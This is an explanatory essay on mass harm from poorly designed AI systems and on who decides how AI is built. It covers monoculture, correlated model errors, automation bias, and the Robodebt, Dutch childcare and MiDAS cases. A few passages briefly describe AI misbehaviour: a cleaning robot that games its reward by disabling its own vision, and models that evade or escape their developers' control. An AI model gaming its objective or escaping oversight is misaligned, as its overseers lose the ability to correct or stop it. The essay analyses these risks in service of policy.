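# Mass Harm from Poorly Designed AI, and Who Should Decide How AI Is Built and Deployed

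## What "poor design", "mass harm" and "deciding" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns in data to work out what to answer or do, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Companies and public bodies use it to screen job applicants, steer cars, write program code and answer questions. Some people argue that because a badly designed AI system could seriously harm very many people, its makers should not decide alone how to build and release it. A common objection is that legislators, the obvious people to step in, understand the technology too poorly to regulate it well.

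Suppose a company makes software that ranks emergency calls, and three hundred cities buy it. The engineers give it a single target of minimizing the average waiting time. Short trips lower the average fastest, so the software sends ambulances to nearby sprained ankles while a man having a heart attack forty minutes out of town waits. Nobody wanted this, and each city sees a few extra deaths a year that look like bad luck. Who should have chosen the target, and who should have had the power to say that the software was not ready?

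### Systems, models and the people behind them

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found no definition of AI that even experts widely accepted; the leading textbook offered eight. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act has since defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system may work with more or less autonomy and may adapt after its release.

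The model is the trained core of an AI system, and one model can be part of thousands of systems. It is a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted in training and used to turn an input into an output. The system is the model plus everything around it, such as the dispatcher's screen, the feed of incoming calls and the rule about when a person may overrule the ranking.

A developer is the organisation that builds or trains an AI system (the EU says "provider"), and a deployer is the organisation that uses it on real cases or real people. In the ambulance example, the company is the developer and the cities are deployers, though one firm can be both. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that deployers need to test AI in their own setting but rarely have the developer's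 information to do so.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Statutes need a measurable criterion, so California's law on such models, SB 53, uses computing power. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later training on top of an earlier model. Computing power only approximates ability, and the law requires a yearly review of the definition from 2027.

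### Poor design

The phrase "poor design" goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world systems. The paper sorts the faults by where the designer goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may write down the wrong objective, as with the ambulance software. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or knock over a vase to clean faster. The designer may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Or the objective may be right but the training poor, so that behavior learned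 in an office becomes dangerous on a factory floor.

This scheme defines failure relative to the designer's intent and treats its causes as technical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched each of three problems to a system in real use to identify what existing frameworks fail to address. A purely technical list can miss factors such as how a system fits into the setting where people use it. Even a sound ranking model may lead to deaths if the dispatcher has only four seconds to overrule it. Poor design therefore means an avoidable fault in a system's goal, in how people build or test it, or in how they fit it into the setting where it is used.

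The key word in that sentence is "avoidable". A fault is avoidable if a careful developer or deployer, with the knowledge and methods of the time, could have found it or limited its effects. The word "accident" can obscure this by suggesting that nobody is to blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about risks to humanity's survival, one reader placed negligence between accident and misuse, because the harm is unintended but someone failed to take care. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

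Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write his letters. Cases are harder when the developer could foresee the abuse, as with a general image generator that will undress anyone in a photograph if a user asks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, treats the user who asks for such a picture as a wrongdoer. It also bars the developer from putting the generator on the market if such pictures are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and reasonable safeguards are missing. That seems right, because the picture is evidence of both the user's misuse and a missing safeguard, which is poor design.

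An app sold for undressing strangers is different because it works as its maker intended. The fault lies in its purpose, and better engineering would make things worse. A product's purpose is not always this clear. Suppose an ambulance operator asks for software that reduces unpaid trips, and the software learns to pass over poor districts. If the operator wanted tidier billing and didn't foresee the result, the objective was badly chosen and the design is poor. Once the operator has read six months of figures showing who waits and has kept the target, the harm has become part of the purpose. The software is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell them apart by inspecting it and has to know what the operator knew.

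Some harm comes from competition among many actors, none of whom has made an obvious mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this structural risk. They give the example of nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensive state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one. To recognise such cases, they suggest asking whether the danger would remain much the same if any one party behaved better.

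The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 is a borderline case between poor design and competitive pressure. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors'. Switching it off was an avoidable fault, so the crash counts as poor design, but competition explains why competent people did it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A better engineer might have left the brake on, but only a rule binding every competitor would have removed the reason to switch it off.

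The last kind of fault is one nobody could have foreseen. Scherer regards this as a special difficulty with AI, since an autonomous system may act in ways its designers and operators did not expect. Suppose a new disease appears whose first symptoms resemble a cold, and the ambulance software, trained on older calls, ranks the patients last. No developer could have known about the disease, but Amodei and colleagues had already listed the general hazard in 2016, which is that conditions change and no longer match the training data. The first wrong rankings are not due to poor design, but the later deaths are if the company and the cities have no way to notice that low-ranked patients are dying and no way to switch the ranking off.

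### Mass harm

Mass harm is serious harm to a large number of people from one system or one shared fault, whether in one event or in many small ones. Its size depends on how many people suffer, how badly, and whether anyone can put it right. Kalkar and colleagues use much the same criteria, among others, to decide which AI systems need an independent check.

Whether a fault causes mass harm depends on how many people it seriously harms, not on the number of events or the total loss in dollars. A fault in a flight-control program that brings down an aircraft with 180 people aboard is a single event, but it could seriously harm all of them. If a fault in a billing program overcharges ten million households by $100 each, the total is $1 billion, but the company can pay it back and most of the households suffer nothing serious. The overcharge alone therefore falls short of mass harm. But if one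 household in a hundred misses its rent because of the bill and loses its home, the fault has seriously harmed 100,000 households, and a refund two years later does not return their homes.

The two faults also differ in how quickly people discover them. A crash starts an inquiry the same day, but an overcharge can continue for years because hardly any customer has lost enough to hire a lawyer and each assumes the mistake affects only them.

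In neither case could the victims have protected themselves. The lawyer Peter Huber, whom Scherer cites, coined "public risk" in 1985 for threats to health or safety that come from mass production, spread widely, and are largely outside the understanding and control of the people at risk. That lack of control is a reason for someone other than the maker to have a say. Huber's definition leaves out lost homes, but the same reason applies to them.

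California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The 50-person threshold has no deep justification. An earlier California Assembly analysis of the same bill listed it as more than 100 people.

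Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the law as a response to possible "mass harm", but the statute covers only a corner of it:

- The requirement of a single incident shuts out the ambulance deaths, scattered over three hundred cities, and the overcharged households.
- Only death, serious injury and property count. Wrongful imprisonment, discrimination and the loss of a job do not.
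- The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or have carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or have evaded control. Wrong medical advice that kills hundreds of patients would ordinarily fit none of these.
- A small, specialised system is outside the law however many people it harms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts roughly five to eight companies within its reach.

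California's definition is deliberately narrow because the legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader. It includes the death of one person, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. It would cover discrimination by a hiring tool, which California's definition doesn't, but it sets no minimum number of people harmed, so it doesn't distinguish mass harm from a single tragedy.

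### Deciding

"Deciding how AI is built and deployed" covers at least six decisions. People decided to build the ambulance software, chose average waiting time as its target, set the tests it had to pass, and judged when it was ready to sell. Each city then chose whether to use it on real calls. Once the deaths come to light, someone has to decide whether to switch it off. The same person may not be fit to make all of these decisions.

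The table shows the position in December 2026. It omits products such as aircraft and medical devices, for which older laws require official approval.

| Decision | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to build | Developer | Developer |
| What objective to set | Developer, sometimes with the deployer | The same, outside a list of banned practices |
| What tests to require | Mostly the developer; some states add duties for frontier models | The AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models; its requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
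| Whether to release | Developer; federal review is voluntary | Developer, outside the banned practices |
| Where to use | Deployer, within state and sector law | Deployer, within the AI Act's bans and sector law |
| When to withdraw | Developer or deployer; no general federal power over AI | Developer or deployer; the Commission may request withdrawal of a general-purpose model |

The American column lists few public bodies because no single comprehensive federal law governs the use, development or deployment of AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). State laws fill some of the gap, for instance on hiring in Illinois. On release, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a scheme under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly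 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced on 10 November would make such reviews compulsory. The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). On withdrawal, a business leaders' group is asking Congress, among other demands, for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

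The EU has more public power, but most of it applies to the later decisions, after a system is built. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. National authorities have comparable powers over high-risk systems that break the rules, though the main duties for those systems do not yet apply. Developers remain largely free to build what they choose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market, and the 2026 amendment on intimate images restricts the sale and use of tools that generate them, but not the development of that capability.

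Neither the United States nor Europe has a regulator that would have chosen a better target for the ambulance software. A city could have required a better target in its contract if someone there had known to ask for one.

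## How one design fault can harm many people

A human dispatcher who sends an ambulance to the wrong patient harms one person and may do better on the next call. If dispatch software used in three hundred cities has a badly chosen target, it makes the same mistake in all of them until someone changes the target.

### From one wrong target to thousands of victims

The engineers choose the program's target once, and the company installs the program in every city, so every dispatcher gets the same bad advice about the same kind of patient. The dispatchers could overrule the program, but it is right about most calls and they have only seconds to decide, so after a few weeks many of them stop checking. The deaths are scattered, so nobody looks for a common cause at first. Correcting the target once somebody finds the cause will help only future patients.

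A rough formula gives the size of the harm:

people harmed = cases per day × share decided wrongly × days until stopped

Suppose the cities together take 20,000 calls a day and the software puts 2% of the callers, or 400 people a day, too far down the list. If the company takes 90 days to find and stop the fault, 36,000 people will have waited too long. If it takes three days, 1,200 will have. These totals equal the number of people harmed only if every call concerns a different person, no dispatcher steps in and every wrong ranking does harm. If only one delayed patient in fifty suffers lasting injury, the totals fall to 720 and 24.

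Lowering the error rate from 2% to 1% might take the engineers a year and would halve the harm. Finding the fault in three days instead of ninety would divide the harm by thirty, and to do that the company mainly needs someone to compare the rankings with what later happened to the patients.

A small error rate can do more harm than a large one because people take longer to notice it. Software that misjudged 20% of calls would cause an uproar on its first day, after 4,000 bad rankings. At 0.2%, it might run for 900 days and produce 36,000.

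Victims are often poorly placed to report a design fault. A patient who waited forty minutes can't know that the software ranked him below someone with a sprained ankle. Others know something is wrong but can't prove it. Under Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt scheme, welfare recipients needed their old payslips to disprove a debt, as Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) explain in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*.

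### Common faults

The formula applies once a fault exists, but sharing a system also changes how the risk of a fault is spread. Suppose a thousand benefit offices with equal caseloads each write their own rule for deciding claims. Each rule has a 1% chance of being faulty, and an office with a faulty rule decides every claim wrongly. If all thousand offices instead buy one system with the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected share of wrong decisions is still 1%.

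The spread around that average differs greatly between the two cases. For n independent rules, each with a chance p of being faulty, the standard deviation of the faulty share (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is √(p(1−p)/n). This is about 0.3% for a thousand rules and about 10% for a single rule. About ten of the thousand separate rules will be faulty, and the chance of more than thirty being faulty is below one in ten million. The offices with the shared system will most likely make no faulty decisions, but there is a one in a hundred chance that all their decisions will be faulty.

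A common fault is a single error that affects every copy or user of a system at once. Even if it causes no more wrong decisions on average over many centuries than separate faults would, it can do more harm, because harm can grow faster than the number of victims. If ten offices out of a thousand fail, the courts can hear the appeals and the other 990 offices can lend staff. If all thousand fail together, appeals wait for years and no office has staff to lend. The fault is also harder to spot when every office has it, because there is no sound office for comparison.

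Real offices are seldom fully independent, since they hire the same consultants and copy each other's forms. If the faults of any two offices have a correlation of ρ (0 means no link, 1 means they always fail together), then n offices spread the risk as well as n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand offices are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the standard deviation rises to about 3%.

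### Algorithmic monoculture

An "algorithmic monoculture" exists when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

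Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a commercial algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining person on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking. The model assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the next one on that list. It also assumes that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately. Under these assumptions, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm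 does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the Kleinberg cited earlier is Jon) proves a limit on the loss. In a broader model with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest still hire candidates whose total value is at least half the best possible total. The proof requires every source of advice to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If advice can violate this condition to any degree, the loss has no limit. The guarantee covers ordinary inaccuracy, but a badly designed system may well rank some kinds of candidate backwards, and then the guarantee weakens or disappears.

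Both models measure what employers gain. Applicants are affected more by whether every employer makes the same mistake. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if they each reject different people, everyone gets at least one.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this by dividing the number of people whom every model fails by the number expected if the models failed independently. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained models for several prediction tasks, either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Training on the same records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong but barely changed the error rates, so checking each model's accuracy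 would not have revealed the problem. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed real job seekers who applied to employers using screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Applicants would have to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent. The study also reanalysed an older experiment that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the rate of rejection everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

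### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Buying from several suppliers would spread the risk if their systems made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if different companies had built them.

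Kim and colleagues also used models to rank real résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job. When each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got employers they liked better, on average, if all employers shared a single model, because the top-ranked applicants had many offers to choose from.

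Language models agree on wrong answers partly because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. To account for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often each pair would agree by chance. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the greatest possible agreement), pairs whose free-form writing was most alike, as judged by a file-compression program, averaged 0.167, and the least alike averaged 0.086. The agreement beyond chance is therefore much smaller than it appears from the 60% figure, but the case of the thousand offices showed that a small correlation is enough to undo the benefit of having many offices.

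The figure is higher for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But all three models also overestimated how often events would happen. Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market of ten copies did no better than one copy alone.

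Diversity among programs can still reduce failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers had separately written the same missile-launch program. This time AI coding agents wrote it, using different models and programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entrance test. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Yet majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single version, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

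Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, the document that told every agent what to build. Using different suppliers does not fix a fault in the specification. If three hundred cities each commissioned a different program, but every contract asked for the shortest average wait, all the programs would still favour the patient with the sprained ankle.

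### People who trust the output

A person who checks each decision could catch errors before they cause harm, so the number of people harmed also depends on the share of errors that the checker misses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, increases that share.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If dispatchers caught the software's errors at the same rates as the radiologists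 did, the number of people in the ambulance example would fall from 36,000 to about 28,900 with inexperienced dispatchers and 19,600 with very experienced ones. Dispatchers might catch fewer errors, because software that is wrong on 2% of calls gives them much less reason to be suspicious than a tool that is wrong 12 times in 40.

Effort also affects how many AI errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Training does not always prevent people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was sound. The sound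 advice may have helped the second group, so the gap does not measure the harm from bad advice alone.

Other studies found people much less easily misled by AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the general public in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the nine had hired online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a medical chatbot, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports and the notes of doctors who did not.

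Human review therefore seems most useful when the reviewer knows the work and has enough time to do it, unlike a dispatcher who has four seconds. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. But awareness may not prevent the bias, since the trained physicians were presumably already aware of it.

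### Correcting the fault once for everybody

A shared system can also make faults easier to fix and find. When the company fixes the ambulance software, all three hundred cities can have the new version the same evening, whereas a thousand offices with their own rules must find and fix ten separate faults. The offices may also take longer to notice those faults. If 20,000 cases a day are spread over a thousand offices, each office handles 20, and a rule that is wrong 2% of the time produces one bad decision there every two and a half days. A central team would see 400 bad decisions a day. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that improvements to shared models and data bring sweeping benefits.

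The argument works best for harm that can be undone. An overcharged household can be refunded, but next month's version will not help the man with the heart attack. Central repair helps with irreversible harm only if it comes early. The repair must also reach every copy, including those on the cities' own machines, and someone must be able to switch the system off, which would be impossible if an advanced system escaped its developer's control.

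A repair can introduce another shared fault. The company can limit the harm by sending the new version to a few cities first. For example, it could start with three of the three hundred cities, which together handle 1% of the calls. If the new version had a fault that affected 2% of calls, and the company found it after three days, 12 people would have waited too long instead of 1,200.

Repairs also don't always reach the people who need them most. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tracked commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the mood of a text from 2020 to 2022, with three competing systems for each task. When a system improved, cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it fixed. Competitors made these repairs separately,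 so the results don't show what a single supplier would achieve. But a supplier that tracked only its average accuracy could easily leave the same people out.

Stopping the harm then depends on whether someone looks at all the cases together and acts on what they find. In the ambulance example, the company can see the rankings in every city, but it would have to tell three hundred customers that its product has caused deaths. The cities have good reason to want the truth, but each sees only its own few deaths.

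## Cases in which automated systems harmed large numbers of people

Public authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used automated systems to police benefit payments, and each wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people or more. The chatbot ChatGPT reaches far more people than those three systems combined, but the number it has harmed is much harder to determine.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight and reduces the payment for any fortnight in which the recipient earns more than a small amount. Recipients report their own earnings, and some report too little. The tax office has figures from employers, but often only a total for the year. From July 2015 to November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government automatically compared the two records to find and recover overpayments with as few staff as possible.

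Its central fault was income averaging. Unless the recipient supplied better information, the program divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and assumed that the person had earned the average in each one. Suppose a café worker earns $1,600 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight.

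| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,600 | $0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full benefit |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | $325 |

The averaged income is $650 above the limit, so the program calculates that the worker received $325 too much in each of 13 fortnights. It raises a debt of $4,225 against someone who owes nothing, and a 10% penalty could bring the total to about $4,650.

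Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so the scheme made its worst mistakes about recipients who took part-time and casual work. Australia had amended its social security laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take such work, according to an analysis on Austaxpolicy.

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the tax office's figure, sometimes for earnings five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), pilots in 2015 had shown that only about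 40% of recipients made contact. Officials could therefore have expected the program to average the incomes of most people it wrote to. By late January 2017, the program had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and also notes many documented deaths connected to the debts. Some of the 433,000 people presumably had small debts and soon got their money back. But even if the scheme seriously harmed only one in a hundred, that is more than 4,000 people, enough to count as mass harm.

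Officials in the Department of Human Services devised the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved its development in February 2015. Lawyers in his department had warned a few months earlier that averaging might conflict with the law, which required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

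The victims and their advocates found the fault quickly. In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December, newspapers were carrying many reports of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. The government kept the scheme running for almost three more years, even though several decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, the social services department first gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and left out the earlier one against it. The formula for the number of people harmed includes the number of days until someone stops the fault, and that number was large here because those who could stop it chose not to.

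Compensating the victims has taken even longer. A class action settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with up to $475 million in compensation. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Those who had repaid money can take $1,750 without proving a loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments are due in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The new settlement also covers a claim that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was, but no court has ruled on that claim.

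Robodebt used no machine learning, so it is evidence about automation in general and only indirectly about AI. Anyone with a calculator could check its central step, yet the scheme still took years to stop. A recipient would have had far more trouble showing what was wrong with a learned model.

Parts of the system were certainly badly built, although some people would call it bad policy rather than poor design. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and nobody had tested the screens on users. Averaging is harder to classify, because officials chose it and it did much of what they wanted, which was to raise debts cheaply. But their stated aim was to recover money that people owed, and averaging could not establish whether they owed it. The officials had chosen a bad measure for a legitimate objective,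 like the company that judged an ambulance service by its average waiting time.

The harm in the first year or so was therefore the result of poor design. By early 2017, the government knew that averaging was harming people and kept using it, so from then on the harm was part of the policy. A proper evaluation of the 2015 pilots could have caught the design fault, but stopping the policy would have required someone with the power to overrule ministers.

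### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and the parents pay part of the cost themselves. After news reports in 2013 about gangs that claimed Dutch benefits for people living in Bulgaria, politicians demanded stricter checks. The authority began using a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores.

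*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor and led to wrongful repayment demands from 2013 to 2019. The Dutch data protection authority found instead that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch, and that the tax authority separately kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted. In both accounts, foreign nationality counted against honest parents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications had no information about why the score was high, so they could hardly correct it.

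Under a separate rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full personal contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance. For example, a family that received €12,000, should have paid €1,000 itself, and could prove only €800 would have to repay all €12,000 because of a €200 gap. The authority also refused payment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

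*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families to the algorithm, and describes widespread financial devastation. The number is a fair indication of the scale, but the algorithm played no part in selecting some of these families. They came under suspicion because officials investigating their childminding agency treated all its customers as suspects, and the repayment rule ruined them too.

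The risk model was poorly designed, because a careful developer could have left out nationality and shown officials the reasons for a score. But most of the harm came from the repayment rule, which was bad law, because even a perfectly fair model would have left a different set of families with the same debts.

Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the scandal over several years. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of parents, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised it to compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her advice. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim.

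### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to make its unemployment agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The system compared claimants' records with records from employers and federal databases. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account.

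*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that MiDAS issued a finding of fraud if a claimant did not reply to the questionnaire within ten days or ticked an answer the system treated as suspicious. It added a penalty of up to four times the benefits and began to take money from the person's wages and tax refunds, all without a prior hearing. A claimant who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 because of a questionnaire in an account he no longer opened. No human took part in these decisions until August 2015.

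The system also lacked some of the evidence it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that state records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major failure in importing data into the $47 million system. But complete data would not have fixed the basic fault, which was treating a discrepancy and a missing reply as proof of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a discrepancy can result from an employer's typing error.

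MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over about two years, according to the legal scholar Gilman. The best-known figure about the system is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) attributed this figure to a state review of some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. Later accounts credit the state's Auditor General and put the number of cases reviewed at about 22,000. In 2017, the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The error rate therefore depends on which cases one counts, but it is very high in both reviews.

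Both figures give the share of MiDAS's accusations that were false, not the share of all claims it judged wrongly. Most accusations can be false even if a system is right about most claims. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a program catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It will accuse 9,000 guilty people and 49,500 innocent ones, so about 85% of its accusations will be false although it is right about 95% of all claims. Because fraud is rare, such a program can reasonably flag files for a person to examine, but it should not impose penalties by itself.

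Claimants who appealed to the state's judges faced a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a FOX 17 (2016) report on an audit by the Auditor General. In cases that did not involve fraud, the judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time, which alone should have made the agency doubt its decisions.

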